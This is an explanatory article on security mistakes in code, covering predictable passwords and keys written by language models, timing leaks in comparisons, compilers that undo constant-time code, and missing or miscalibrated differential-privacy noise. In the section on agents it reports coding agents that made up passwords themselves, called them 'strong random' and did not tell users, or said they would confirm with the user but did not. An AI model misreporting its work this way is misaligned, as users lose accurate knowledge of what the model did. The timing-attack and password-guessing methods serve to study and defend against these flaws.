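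Controlled experiments ask for security code outright, so the code's purpose is clear. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, write 23,760 Java programs for twelve security tasks. When the prompt contained only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's misused a security function. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes on the task of generating random numbers for cryptography.

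That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about substitution. In this task, the researchers looked for constant or predictable seeds. They counted a program as valid only if it used the required function library, so a program that used Java's ordinary generator instead would have been excluded from the misuse rate. The result also rests on at most 90 programs, from three wordings of the task with 30 attempts each. The task also named cryptography, which a request for a password-reset page does not.

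The rest of the experiment tested whether security advice helps. A short instruction to write secure, modern code cut GPT-5.5's misuse rate across all twelve tasks by 18.9 percentage points, but Llama's by only 5.2. Relevant documentation and code examples retrieved by the better search methods cut the rates by 22 to 31 points for GPT-5.5 and 29 to 33 for Llama. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 descriptions of known mistakes, they detected none of those mistakes in 1,016 valid programs. However, the descriptions covered the same mistakes the researchers checked for, so the result may not hold for other mistakes.

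*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026), from the same university group, measures this substitution most directly. It counts a program as a failure if it uses an ordinary generator, or a predictable seed, for a security-sensitive value. Five open models each wrote 600 programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, and the evaluators labelled between 58% and 69% of them secure, depending on the model. The remaining 31% to 42% include programs that used both kinds of generator and programs that the evaluators could not classify, so not all of them are failures. The models are small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and well behind the strongest ones now in use.

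The experiments suggest that strong models usually use secure random numbers when they know they are writing cryptographic code, and that small models often do not. Little research has measured how often a strong model recognises the need in an ordinary request that never mentions security. The counts also exclude passwords and keys that a model makes up itself instead of writing code to generate them.

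## Passwords and keys made up by the language model

A coding agent that needs a password can call a secure generator, but it can also write the characters itself, just as it writes any other text. Suppose a developer asks for a web application with a database. The database needs an administrator password, which the developer may not have thought about, and the agent puts this in a configuration file:

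```yaml
environment:
  MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB
```

The example comes from *Vibe Password Generation*, a February 2026 study by the security firm Irregular. The agent could have run `openssl rand -base64 24` instead, which draws 192 bits from a secure generator. Either password would let the application connect to the database, so both would pass a functional test.

Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024) warned that Claude and ChatGPT suggested "random" passwords that were not random. Irregular later measured how far from random such passwords are.

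### Why a model writes likely strings

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and in a random-looking password a token is often a single character. At each step the model computes a score zᵢ for every possible token i. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and less even when it is low.

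A language model chooses every password partly by chance. But training raises the scores of likely continuations, whereas a secure password needs every character to be equally likely. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), reader Vesselin Bontchev wrote that "programs designed to generate statistically likely words happen to generate statistically likely passwords".

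The same bias appears in much simpler requests. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they ruled out 42, 52% of the answers were 37.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to make this worse. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked two small open models for a random digit and read the probabilities from the models. The raw versions gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the versions with further training put 66% and 69% on a single digit.

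### Fifty requests for a password

Irregular sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The model returned only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times. All 50 contained L, 9, m, 2, $ and #. None repeated a character, although only about one in six random 16-character passwords has no repeats.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a whole password, but their patterns were just as obvious. Of the 50 passwords from each model, 44 of GPT-5.2's began with "v" and 41 of Gemini's began with "K" or "k".

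To estimate the entropy, Irregular used Shannon's formula, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the possible values. The first character of the Claude passwords was G 26 times, k nine times, g seven times, and x, T, K and j twice each. The probabilities are therefore 0.52, 0.18, 0.14 and four times 0.04, which gives

H = 0.49 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.74 = 2.08 bits.

If all 70 characters in Irregular's character set were equally likely, the first character would have log₂ 70 ≈ 6.13 bits of entropy. Over all 16 positions, the estimate for the model's passwords is about 27 bits, compared with 98 if the characters were random. An attacker would need roughly 134 million guesses, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds if the attacker has stolen the stored, scrambled password and can test guesses against it quickly. Guessing would take longer if the service used a deliberately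 slow scrambling method.

A sample of only fifty passwords lowers this method's estimate. Fifty truly random passwords would have scored only about 80 bits, so the sample size explains some of the gap but far from all of it. Adding up the positions separately raises the estimate, because it treats the characters as independent. All 26 passwords that begin with G continue with `7$kL9#m`, so an attacker who has guessed the G can predict the next seven characters.

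Entropy is also an average, so it can hide how likely the most common password is. An attacker who tried only that password would have been right 36% of the time in Irregular's sample. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, but even a quarter is far too high. Locking an account after five wrong guesses offers little protection when the attacker's first guess may be right.

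Irregular could estimate the entropy of a GPT-5.2 password from the model's own probabilities because OpenAI's interface reports the five most likely tokens at each step. In one 20-character password, the first character had an estimated 2.19 bits of entropy, and its most likely value had a probability of 46%. At the fifteenth character, the digit 2 had a probability of 99.7%. The whole password had about 20 bits, equivalent to roughly a million guesses, compared with more than 120 bits for 20 random characters. This estimate is based on a single password and is somewhat too low because it treats all characters outside the top five as one option. For the first character, the error is at most about 1.1 bits.

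### Strength meters and temperature

Common strength meters did not detect the problem. KeePass, a popular password manager, rated a password from Claude at around 100 bits, and the estimator zxcvbn gave its cracking time as "centuries". These tools check one password at a time for things like dictionary words and familiar formats, and a single password from Claude contains nothing suspicious. Irregular noticed the pattern as soon as it compared two passwords.

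Passwords from older models sometimes failed even this kind of check. Kaspersky (2025), a security company that sells a password manager, generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and ran them through its own strength test. 88% of DeepSeek's passwords failed, as did 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's. According to SecurityBrief UK, DeepSeek and Llama produced variants of "password" such as `P@ssw0rd`, which many strength meters would catch.

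ChatGPT's better score may be too generous. Three of its passwords that SecurityBrief UK prints contain the same 12 characters in different orders: `qLUx@^9Wp#YZ`, `LU#@^9WpYqxZ` and `YLU@x#Wp9q^Z`. Someone who knew those characters would have about 479 million orderings to try, or 29 bits of entropy.

In Irregular's tests, raising the temperature made Claude repeat its most common password less often but did not stop the repetition. At 0.0, all ten requests produced that password. At 1.0, the highest setting Claude allows, two of ten still did. The main tests used 0.7, a value picked by the coding agent that wrote the test scripts, which the researchers did not notice at first.

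Raising the temperature helps so little because of how the formula for pᵢ turns scores into probabilities. On some of the requests that Jang and colleagues tested, the top answer scored more than 14 points above the runner-up. A gap of 14 makes the top answer exp(14/T) times as likely as the runner-up, which is 1.2 million times at a temperature of 1 and about 1,100 times at 2, the highest temperature available for GPT-4o. Gu and colleagues tested temperatures as high as 10. The samples remained measurably biased, and the models increasingly failed to answer in the required format.

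### When agents write the password themselves

An agent that can run commands can use a proper tool to generate a password or key instead of relying on its own token probabilities. Irregular found that whether agents used one depended on the model version and on small differences in the request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually wrote the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5. With the newer Opus 4.6, it usually ran `openssl rand` or something similar if the user said "Please generate a password", but wrote the password itself if the user said "Please suggest a password". The wording made the same difference with Google's Gemini-CLI. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes wrote the password without a tool, while calling it a "strong random password" in its reasoning.

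The word "secure" also made a difference. Requests to "set up a secure MariaDB server" often led some agents to generate the database password properly. When the user asked for a MariaDB server and then for a root user, without "secure", the agents might make up the password themselves, even though the root user has full control of the database in both cases.

Some agents did not tell the user that the model had made up the password itself. In one run on Opus 4.5, Claude Code reasoned that the request was simple and needed no tools, but did not say so in its reply. In a run on GPT-5.2-Codex, the agent planned to generate the password without external tools and to "confirm with the user", but then asked only about length and character types. Irregular describes what the agents "typically" or "sometimes" did without giving counts, so its tests show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

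Keys have the same problem. One agent wrote this line for a web service:

```python
API_KEY = os.environ.get("API_KEY", "sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d")
```

If the operator forgets to set a key, the service silently uses the one in the code. After that key's prefix, digits and letters alternate through all 24 characters. This would happen by chance in about one in 36 million random keys, so the key clearly did not come from a random generator. A key with this pattern can still have up to 71 bits of entropy, so it is not necessarily easy to guess, but anyone who can read the source code has it.

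*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 silent failures of coding agents and found a password, token or signing key written into the code in ten of them. The login code around the secret was often correct, which made the mistake easy to miss in a functional review.

A language model that runs code to make a password can still produce a weak one. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python and asked them for random digits. The models called `random.randint()`, which uses Python's ordinary generator, and the results kept repeating, probably because the environment started every run with the same seed. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock made the digits more evenly distributed. That is good enough for random digits, but a password made this way would have the weakness behind the "Milk Sad" thefts, a seed with too few possible values. The `openssl rand`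 command avoids both problems.

### Replications, newer models and real code

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, repeated the test with 40 models from 11 providers and 200 passwords from each model. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, with only 35% of its passwords unique. The GPT-5 family never repeated a password but still reused fragments. The most heavily reused fragment was `Gx#8dL`, which appeared in 96% of the passwords from Llama 3.3 70B.

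The replication confirms the bias but not the particular strings. Every Claude Opus password in GitGuardian's sample began with a lowercase letter, while 30 of Irregular's 50 began with a capital. The fragment `vQ7!mZ` appears in 21 of Irregular's 50 GPT-5.2 passwords and in 6% of GitGuardian's. Differences in prompts and settings may explain this, and Irregular says it ran Claude without the usual background instructions. A real attacker would have to guess the model and the circumstances as well as the password. The estimate of 27 bits is therefore too low for passwords found in actual projects, though perhaps not by much, since a thousand equally likely set-ups would add only about ten bits.

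For some newer models, the evidence comes from related tasks. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models for 1,000 random 16-character strings. None used the 95 permitted characters evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of them at least once, while Kimi K2.5 used only 29.

Gu and colleagues tested how an attacker could exploit bias in a model's random choices. They told models to inspect one of four servers on each request, choosing each with equal probability. If a model did this, an attacker who always picked the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded 99.9% of the time because the model almost never inspected one of the four.

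GitGuardian also looked for model-written passwords in real code. It recorded which characters tend to follow which in each model's output, then compared those patterns with 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed about 28,000 as model-written, or fewer than one in a thousand, and concluded that the problem is not widespread. GitGuardian set strict criteria and could see only public code, so it probably missed many. But a false-alarm rate of one in 1,200 would account for all 28,000. The evidence is firmer for 41 code changes that contained a password suspected to come from an Anthropic model, because they also named Claude as co-author.

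A language model can give thousands of strangers the password it generates most often, so an attacker who generates a few hundred passwords with the same model learns something about all of theirs. People make up bad passwords too, but their habits differ from person to person. A reader of Schneier on Security admitted that even people who know better, when in a hurry, press keys that are not quite random.

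## Comparisons whose running time reveals the secret

A secret that nobody could guess in one go may be easy to find one character at a time, if the function that checks guesses takes longer over better ones. The ordinary way to compare two strings is to read them from the left and stop at the first difference:

```c
int equal(const uint8_t *a, const uint8_t *b, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
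        if (a[i] != b[i]) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

Stopping at the first difference saves work, because one difference is enough to show that the two values are unequal. But the function then runs slightly longer when the first byte of a guess is right, and longer still when the second is right too.

Suppose a server holds a secret 16-byte token. An attacker submits 256 guesses, one for each possible first byte, and times the replies. The reply to the guess with the correct first byte takes a little longer because the server goes on to compare the second byte. The attacker keeps that first byte and finds the remaining bytes the same way. (The last byte needs no timing, because the server accepts the right guess.) The search takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Without the timing, the attacker would have to get all 16 bytes right at once, out of 2¹²⁸ possibilities. For the reset service's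 43-character tokens, the timing attack takes at most 43 × 64 = 2,752 guesses.

An attacker can use the same method to forge messages. Web services often protect a message with an authentication code, a short string that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The server computes the correct code for each message it receives and compares it with the one it was sent. Mayer and Sandin (2014) explain in *TimeTrial* that an attacker can send any message they choose and work out its code byte by byte, without learning the key. Authentication codes are better targets than reset tokens because the correct code for a message stays the same until the key changes, while reset tokens usually expire.

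The cryptographer Paul Kocher started this line of research in 1996, when he showed that precise timings of cryptographic operations could reveal entire private keys. In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh extracted private keys from a web server over a local network. Both attacks exploited the arithmetic of encryption. Comparisons drew attention later. In 2009 the security engineer Nate Lawson reported that Keyczar, a Google cryptographic library, checked authentication codes with a comparison that stopped at the first wrong byte.

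The mistake is widespread. *Empirical Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities Causing Timing Side Channels* (Kholoosi, Babar and Yilmaz, 2023) examined the fixes for 67 timing vulnerabilities in ordinary applications, not cryptographic libraries. Unsafe comparisons caused 60 of them. The affected programs included WordPress, the network software OpenVPN and the data-streaming platform Kafka. The Kafka fix replaced Java's `Arrays.equals` with `MessageDigest.isEqual`.

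### How many measurements an attack needs

So far the attacker has had a perfect stopwatch. In reality the time a reply takes to arrive varies from one request to the next, usually by far more than the comparison does. Engineers call this variation jitter. Let σ be its standard deviation and δ the difference that the attacker wants to detect. Averaging n measurements shrinks the spread to σ/√n, and the difference begins to stand out when σ/√n is about as small as δ. The attacker therefore needs roughly

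n ≈ (σ/δ)²

measurements for each candidate. With 10 microseconds of jitter and a difference of 10 nanoseconds, σ/δ is 1,000 and n is a million. All 4,096 candidates together would take about four billion requests, or 47 days at 1,000 requests a second.

A million measurements is a minimum for plain averaging. To pick one candidate out of 256 reliably, the attacker needs an average several times more precise, which takes ten or more times as many measurements. But network delays have a lower limit and no upper one, so an attacker can often do better than averaging by comparing only the faster replies.

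Ten microseconds of jitter is also optimistic for the internet. *Timeless Timing Attacks*, by Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, reports jitter of 15 to 45 microseconds between machines in the same data centre, and about one millisecond between the researchers' university in Belgium and a data centre elsewhere in Europe. On the longer connection, the formula predicts that an attacker needs about 2,700 requests to detect a difference of 20 microseconds, and the researchers needed 2,926. For a difference of 10 nanoseconds, the formula predicts about ten billion measurements per candidate.

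### Comparing without an early exit

The usual defence is to read every byte, whatever the earlier ones showed:

```c
int equal_ct(const uint8_t *a, const uint8_t *b, size_t n) {
    uint8_t diff = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        diff |= a[i] ^ b[i];
    return diff == 0;
}
```

The variable `diff` starts at zero and becomes nonzero if any two compared bytes differ. The loop always runs n times because nothing inside it can end it early. In each round, the operator `^` (exclusive or) compares two bytes and produces a 1 for each bit that differs, so the result is zero only if the bytes are equal. The operator `|=` then copies any 1s into `diff`, and no later round can remove them. The last line returns true if `diff` is still zero. An attacker already learns from the reply whether the guess was right, and timing the function reveals only n.

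OpenVPN's developers added such a function in their repair, and Python's `compare_digest` works similarly. According to Kholoosi and colleagues, PHP's equivalent, `hash_equals`, returns at once if the two strings have different lengths. That is harmless for reset tokens, whose length is public, but it would reveal the length of a password.

Another defence keeps the early exit but makes it useless to the attacker:

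```python
def check_token(submitted, stored):
    key = secrets.token_bytes(32)
    a = hmac.digest(key, submitted.encode(), "sha256")
    b = hmac.digest(key, stored.encode(), "sha256")
    return a == b
```

A keyed hash turns a string and a secret key into 32 bytes that nobody without the key can predict. Equal tokens produce equal hashes, but if the submitted token differs from the stored one in even one character, the number of leading bytes their hashes share is a matter of chance. The running time of `==` still varies, but on average it is no longer for a guess with 42 correct characters than for a guess with none. A fresh key for every call also keeps the attacker from collecting information over many requests.

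The key matters because, with an ordinary hash, an attacker could compute the hashes of their own guesses and use the timing to learn the first few bytes of the stored secret's hash. That would not help against a token with 256 bits of entropy, but if the secret were a password that a person had made up, the attacker could rule out most candidates on their own computer.

### Whether such attacks work over the internet

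A remote attacker who needs ten billion measurements per candidate seems to pose no threat, and Mayer and Sandin largely agree. On an Intel i5 processor, they found that each additional matching piece added about 0.22 nanoseconds to Python's `==` and 7.65 nanoseconds to Java's string comparison. Both figures are below the 10 nanoseconds assumed above, though they warn that the true figures could be somewhat higher because their test loops may have let the processor work unusually fast.

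A bigger obstacle is that modern processors compare eight bytes or more in a single step, so a guess takes longer to reject only if its first eight characters are all correct. An attacker on the reset service would have to try up to 64⁸, or about 281 trillion, values for those characters before getting a slower reply. The figure of 4,096 guesses applies only where the machine compares one byte at a time.

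Mayer and Sandin found that Java's comparison time on a small ARM computer rose steadily, by about 19 nanoseconds for each matching byte. On an Arduino, a hobbyist's circuit board with a 16-megahertz processor, each byte took 460 nanoseconds. There, they could tell over a local network whether a string differed at the first character or the tenth. They concluded that attacks on ordinary comparison are feasible against embedded devices but highly unlikely to succeed against modern servers.

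Attackers can also remove much of the noise by renting a machine in the same cloud data centre as the target, where Mayer and Sandin could detect differences of about 100 nanoseconds. Van Goethem and colleagues found a way to get the same precision from anywhere. Their attack puts two requests in one network packet, so both reach the server together, with the same network delay. One request takes a known time to process, and the other takes a time that depends on the secret. The server processes both at once and sends each reply as soon as it is ready, so the attacker can note which reply comes first without timing either one. Delays on the way back don't matter, because numbering in the network protocol preserves the order in which the replies left.

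The server decrypts the two requests one after the other, which gives the first a head start. To compensate, the researchers added about 40 meaningless parameters to the first request's web address. The server had to read these parameters before it could start processing that request.

With this method they detected a difference of 100 nanoseconds over the internet from about 40,000 pairs of requests. Ordinary timing over the same connections could not detect a difference smaller than 10 microseconds. They also used the method on a real target, the search function of HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws to companies. Searches with no results finished sooner, and fewer than 20 pairs were enough to tell whether a keyword appeared in a company's confidential reports. Other people had already reported the same leak to HackerOne, but nobody had shown that an attack would work.

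HackerOne's leak came from a database search, which takes far longer than comparing a few bytes. For a difference of 500 nanoseconds, the method needed 1,610 pairs, close to the 1,600 that the square rule predicts. For 10 nanoseconds, the rule gives about four million pairs per candidate, or 16 billion for a 16-byte token. These estimates are probably too low. The rule predicts 70,000 pairs at 75 nanoseconds, yet the attack failed on at least one of nine servers even with up to 100,000 pairs. The attack also requires a server that handles several requests at once over one connection, and many large sites sit behind an intermediary that passes requests on separately.

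Specialists still disagree about how small a timing difference attackers can exploit. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known research team considered leaks below 100 nanoseconds unexploitable, while the security engineer Hubert Kario argues that a difference of a single clock cycle, less than a nanosecond on most computers, can be detected over a local network. Records of real attacks can't settle the matter because, as Kholoosi and colleagues point out, a timing attack may leave only some suspicious entries in an access log, so nobody knows how often attackers try it.

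On this evidence, the altered `check_token` is the least serious of the three losses in the reset service. If it runs on a modern server and the adversary can only send requests over the internet, no published attack comes close to recovering a token. `compare_digest` is still worth using because it has no downside, and because the size of the leak depends on the processor and the language's internals. Programmers rarely check these details, which may change later, for example if the same code is reused on a door lock.

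Login pages often have a related leak that is much easier to exploit. Many programs skip the deliberately slow scrambling of the submitted password if the username does not exist. An attacker can then find out who has an account by timing failed logins. Mayer and Sandin could see this difference clearly over the internet with 1,000 requests of each kind, and thought fewer would do. It accounts for the other seven vulnerabilities that Kholoosi and colleagues examined. Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, fixed its version by checking the submitted password against a dummy whenever the username is unknown. (The dummy comes from Java's ordinary random number generator, which is fine here, since it protects nothing.)

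### Compilers that undo constant-time code

Even if a programmer writes `equal_ct`, the compiler may remove its protection, as with deleted memory wipes, as long as the function still returns the same answers. For example, it could make the loop exit as soon as `diff` is nonzero, because the answer can't change after that.

Compilers have done this to more important code. Kyber is an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and the US government standardised it as ML-KEM. One step of its reference program turns each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1,665. In simplified form, the code was:

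```c
mask = -((msg[i] >> j) & 1);
coefficient = mask & 1665;
```

The first line picks out one bit and negates it to make a mask. Negating 0 gives 0, and negating 1 gives a number whose bits are all 1s. The second line keeps only the bits of 1,665 that are also set in the mask, so the result is either 0 or 1,665. The code is written in this roundabout way so that the processor performs the same operations for both values of the bit.

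Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported that recent versions of the Clang compiler detected that the code amounts to testing a bit. Under several common settings, they produced a branch, an instruction that makes the processor take a different path depending on the secret. Purnal's test attack, running on the same laptop as the program, recovered a secret key in about ten minutes by timing whole decryptions, without needing to isolate the faulty step. The leak depended on the compiler settings. Two of the most common ones produced both the branch and a faster version without it, and the program appeared to run the faster version.

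Kyber's maintainers quickly published a fix. In the discussion that followed, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked whether the fix would fail once someone turned on optimisation across separate source files. He recommended writing such steps directly in machine instructions, which the compiler leaves alone, and checking the compiled program automatically.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how common the problem is by compiling eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of two compilers, for six types of processor. They ran each program with different secret keys and compared the branches it took and the memory it read. In 7.5% of the 5,716 programs, the compiler had introduced at least one branch that depended on a secret. One affected library had a formal proof that its source code was free of such leaks.

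The 7.5% comes from tests that deliberately included old compilers and unusual settings, so it does not describe software in everyday use. The researchers found fewer leaks on the most common processors and did not test whether an attacker could exploit each leak. But the specialists who wrote these libraries were trying to prevent such leaks. Tsoupidi and colleagues report that only 2 of 11 popular cryptographic libraries test the compiled program for timing leaks during development.

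Programmers try to prevent the optimiser from undoing constant-time code, with mixed success. RustSec's *Non-constant-time code generation on ARM32 targets* (2026) reports a leak on 32-bit ARM processors in a library whose only purpose is to choose between two values in constant time. The library used a Rust feature meant to prevent such optimisations, but the compiler inserted a branch anyway. A later version writes the critical step in machine instructions.

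A more lasting solution would let programmers tell the compiler what they need. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a new command that chooses between two values and that LLVM, the framework behind Clang and Rust, must never turn into a branch. LLVM's developers were still reviewing it in December 2025. Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026) went further and modified a compiler to remove leaks automatically. The programmer marks a value as secret, and the compiler rewrites any loop that could stop early because of that value, such as the one in an ordinary password check, so that it always runs to the end.

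Removing branches does not guarantee equal running times. The usual rules for constant-time code forbid branches and memory accesses that depend on a secret, but *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) notes that on many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. The keyed-hash version of `check_token` has an advantage here because its final comparison does not need to run in constant time.

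### Evidence on AI-written code

Few studies have directly measured how often language models write comparisons that leak secrets through timing. The figures for weak random numbers can't be used to estimate this rate, since a model that reliably picks a secure generator may still compare tokens with `==`.

There is reason to expect language models to make this mistake, because they are trained on text like the public tutorials and upvoted forum answers in which Mayer and Sandin found leaking comparisons. But they are also trained on the repairs and on documentation that recommends `compare_digest`, so their training material doesn't show which comparison they would write. The vulnerabilities that Kholoosi and colleagues collected don't show this either. Their data end in December 2022, before coding assistants came into wide use, so they mostly record human mistakes.

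*ZeroLeak* (2023) comes closest to the subject, but it deals with repair. It describes a tool that uses language models to rewrite leaking code in constant-time form, and a checker that finds where a program's path or memory accesses depend on a secret. Success at that task would show that a model can write constant-time code when someone asks for it and points to the leak, but not what the model writes when a user asks for a password-reset page.

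A benchmark could easily miss this mistake. Exploit tests like those Siddiq and colleagues used would have to time the program to catch it, and for Python on a modern server the timing difference is so small that even a careful test might find nothing. Reading the code would be simpler. Researchers could ask models to write programs that check the signature on an incoming payment notice, for example, and count how many use ordinary equality.

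Researchers counting how often a model writes unsafe comparisons would have to exclude programs that don't need their own constant-time comparison. Many programs pass the password to a library function that compares it safely, and others compare only public values, such as version numbers. The researchers would also have to leave constant time out of the request, to test whether the model uses a constant-time comparison without being asked.

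## Differential-privacy noise that is missing or too small

The third change to the reset service removed the noise from the weekly count of active users, so a reader who knew whether every other user was active could work out whether the remaining one was. Differential privacy limits how much such a reader can learn. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and companies including Google, Apple and Microsoft have used it. The protection depends on the amount of noise, but a program that adds too little still runs normally.

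### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set A of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A].

One person's data can make any result at most exp(ε) times as likely as it would be without that data. That factor is 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1 and 148 when ε is 5. D and D′ can be swapped in the formula, so one person's data also can't make a result less than 1/exp(ε) times as likely. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person was active, seeing a figure published at ε = 1 can raise that to at most 73%, whatever else the reader knows and however powerful their computer is.

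Many systems use a looser version that adds a small number δ, such as one in 100,000, to the right-hand side to allow for rare outcomes that break the limit.

"Differ in one person's data" has two common meanings. Under add-or-remove, one dataset contains one more record than the other, so the number of records is secret. Under replace-one, both datasets have the same size but one record has different contents, so the size can be public. The choice affects how much noise a program needs. If each person contributes a number between −10 and 10 to a total, adding or removing someone changes the total by at most 10, but replacing someone can change it by as much as 20.

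### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

The sensitivity of a query f is the most that one person's data can change its exact answer:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all neighbours D and D′.

A count of active users has a sensitivity of 1. To publish the count privately, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from the Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). The number b is its scale, and the noise has an average size of b. Calibration means choosing b from the sensitivity and the desired privacy:

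b = Δ/ε.

The proof that this works takes only a few lines. Let y be any number the procedure might publish. Its density is exp(−|y − f(D)|/b)/(2b) if the data are D, and the same expression with f(D′) if the data are D′. Dividing the first by the second gives

exp((|y − f(D′)| − |y − f(D)|)/b).

The distances from y to the two exact answers differ by at most the distance between the answers, which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most exp(Δ/b) = exp(ε). Since this bound holds for every y, it also holds for every set A of outputs.

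Rounding the noisy result to a whole number, as `weekly_count` does, doesn't weaken the guarantee, and neither does any other calculation that uses only the noisy result.

At ε = 1, the noise added to the weekly count has a scale of 1. The true count is 100 if the person in question was inactive and 101 if they were active.

| Published figure | Probability if the count is 100 | Probability if the count is 101 |
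|---|---|---|
| 99 or less | 30.3% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 39.3% | 19.2% |
| 101 | 19.2% | 39.3% |
| 102 or more | 11.2% | 30.3% |

The probabilities in each row differ by at most a factor of 2.72. A reader who guesses that the person was active whenever the figure is 101 or more will be right about 70% of the time. That is better than chance, but the person can still plausibly deny having been active.

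### What each mistake does

The proof also gives the real ε of a badly calibrated program, which is the true sensitivity divided by the noise scale. A mistake can make the noise smaller than intended or the sensitivity larger than the programmer assumed.

With no noise, the published figure is 101 if the person was active and 100 if not, so the reader can always tell whether the person was active. The release does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

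With half the intended scale, the real ε is 2. One person's data can then make a result 7.4 times as likely, and the reader's guess is right 82% of the time. A programmer can easily make this mistake by calculating the sensitivity under add-or-remove and then promising privacy under replace-one. For a total of numbers between −10 and 10, the sensitivity is 10 under add-or-remove but 20 under replace-one.

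The noise can also be exactly as large as the programmer intended and still be too small. Suppose the service gives every active user two credits and publishes the total:

```python
def weekly_credits(active_users):
    return round(2 * len(active_users) + laplace_noise(scale=1 / EPSILON))
```

Adding one user now changes the exact answer from 200 to 202, so the sensitivity is 2, but the noise scale is still set for a sensitivity of 1. The real ε is again 2. Doubling the count *after* adding the noise would have been fine, because the noisy count is already private.

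Diffprivlib, IBM's Python library for differential privacy, has the same weakness. Damien Desfontaines, who maintained a different privacy library at the time, criticises it in *Don't use diffprivlib*. Diffprivlib's histogram function lets the user give some records more weight than others but does not increase the noise to match, so any weight above 1 breaks the privacy guarantee.

Duplicate entries cause the same problem. If `active_users` holds one entry for each login, someone who logged in 30 times changes the count by 30, so the real ε is 30.

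Programmers also sometimes pass the variance of normally distributed noise, σ², to a function that expects the standard deviation, σ. Many systems use this noise with the looser (ε, δ) version of differential privacy, and a common formula for ε below 1 is σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For the proportion of 1,000 users who were active, Δ is 0.001 under replace-one. With ε close to 1 and δ at one in 100,000, σ should be about 0.0048. Passing the variance, about 0.000023, makes the noise roughly 200 times too small.

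When σ is above 1, the same mistake makes the noise too large. People may well investigate a count that is far off, but they are unlikely to question a proportion that is unusually accurate.

Some programmers also use that formula outside the range for which it was proved. *SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong) tested methods for protecting private examples in a language model's prompt. At large values of ε, the formula gave too little noise, and the measured leakage exceeded the promised limit. One method's sensitivity calculation was also wrong when all the examples formed a single group.

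Finally, a program can add the right noise each time but miscount how many times it adds it. Two results that each use ε can together reveal as much as one result at 2ε. If a program releases 52 weekly counts at ε = 1 each, the total privacy loss for a user who was active all year could be up to ε = 52.

### Why the output still looks right

A single published figure doesn't show how much noise it contains, and its readers don't have the exact answer to compare it with.

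The developer can compare the figure with the exact answer, but that test favours too little noise, as the reset service's tests did. Halving the noise scale halves the average error, from 1 user to 0.5, so a team that chose between two programs by accuracy alone would pick the one with the weaker guarantee.

Testing the noise function would catch only some of these mistakes. A developer could call `laplace_noise(scale=1)` a hundred thousand times and check that the average absolute value of the results is close to 1. The noise function in `weekly_credits` would pass this test, because the mistake is in the line that doubles the count. That line contains no randomness, and its arithmetic is correct.

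### An audit of twelve libraries

Specialists make these mistakes too. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* reports that a 2026 audit of 12 open-source differential-privacy libraries found 13 violations. (The paper's summary table marks 12 faults, one of which made the software too cautious.) In *Research post*, two of the auditors, Erb and Fitzsimons, say that the teams behind such libraries often include people who did the original research.

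The auditors suspected that most faults would be in the code that prepares the data, works out the sensitivity and chooses the scale, and few in the noise functions. Their tool, Re:cord-play, checks this surrounding code by running the program twice on neighbouring datasets.

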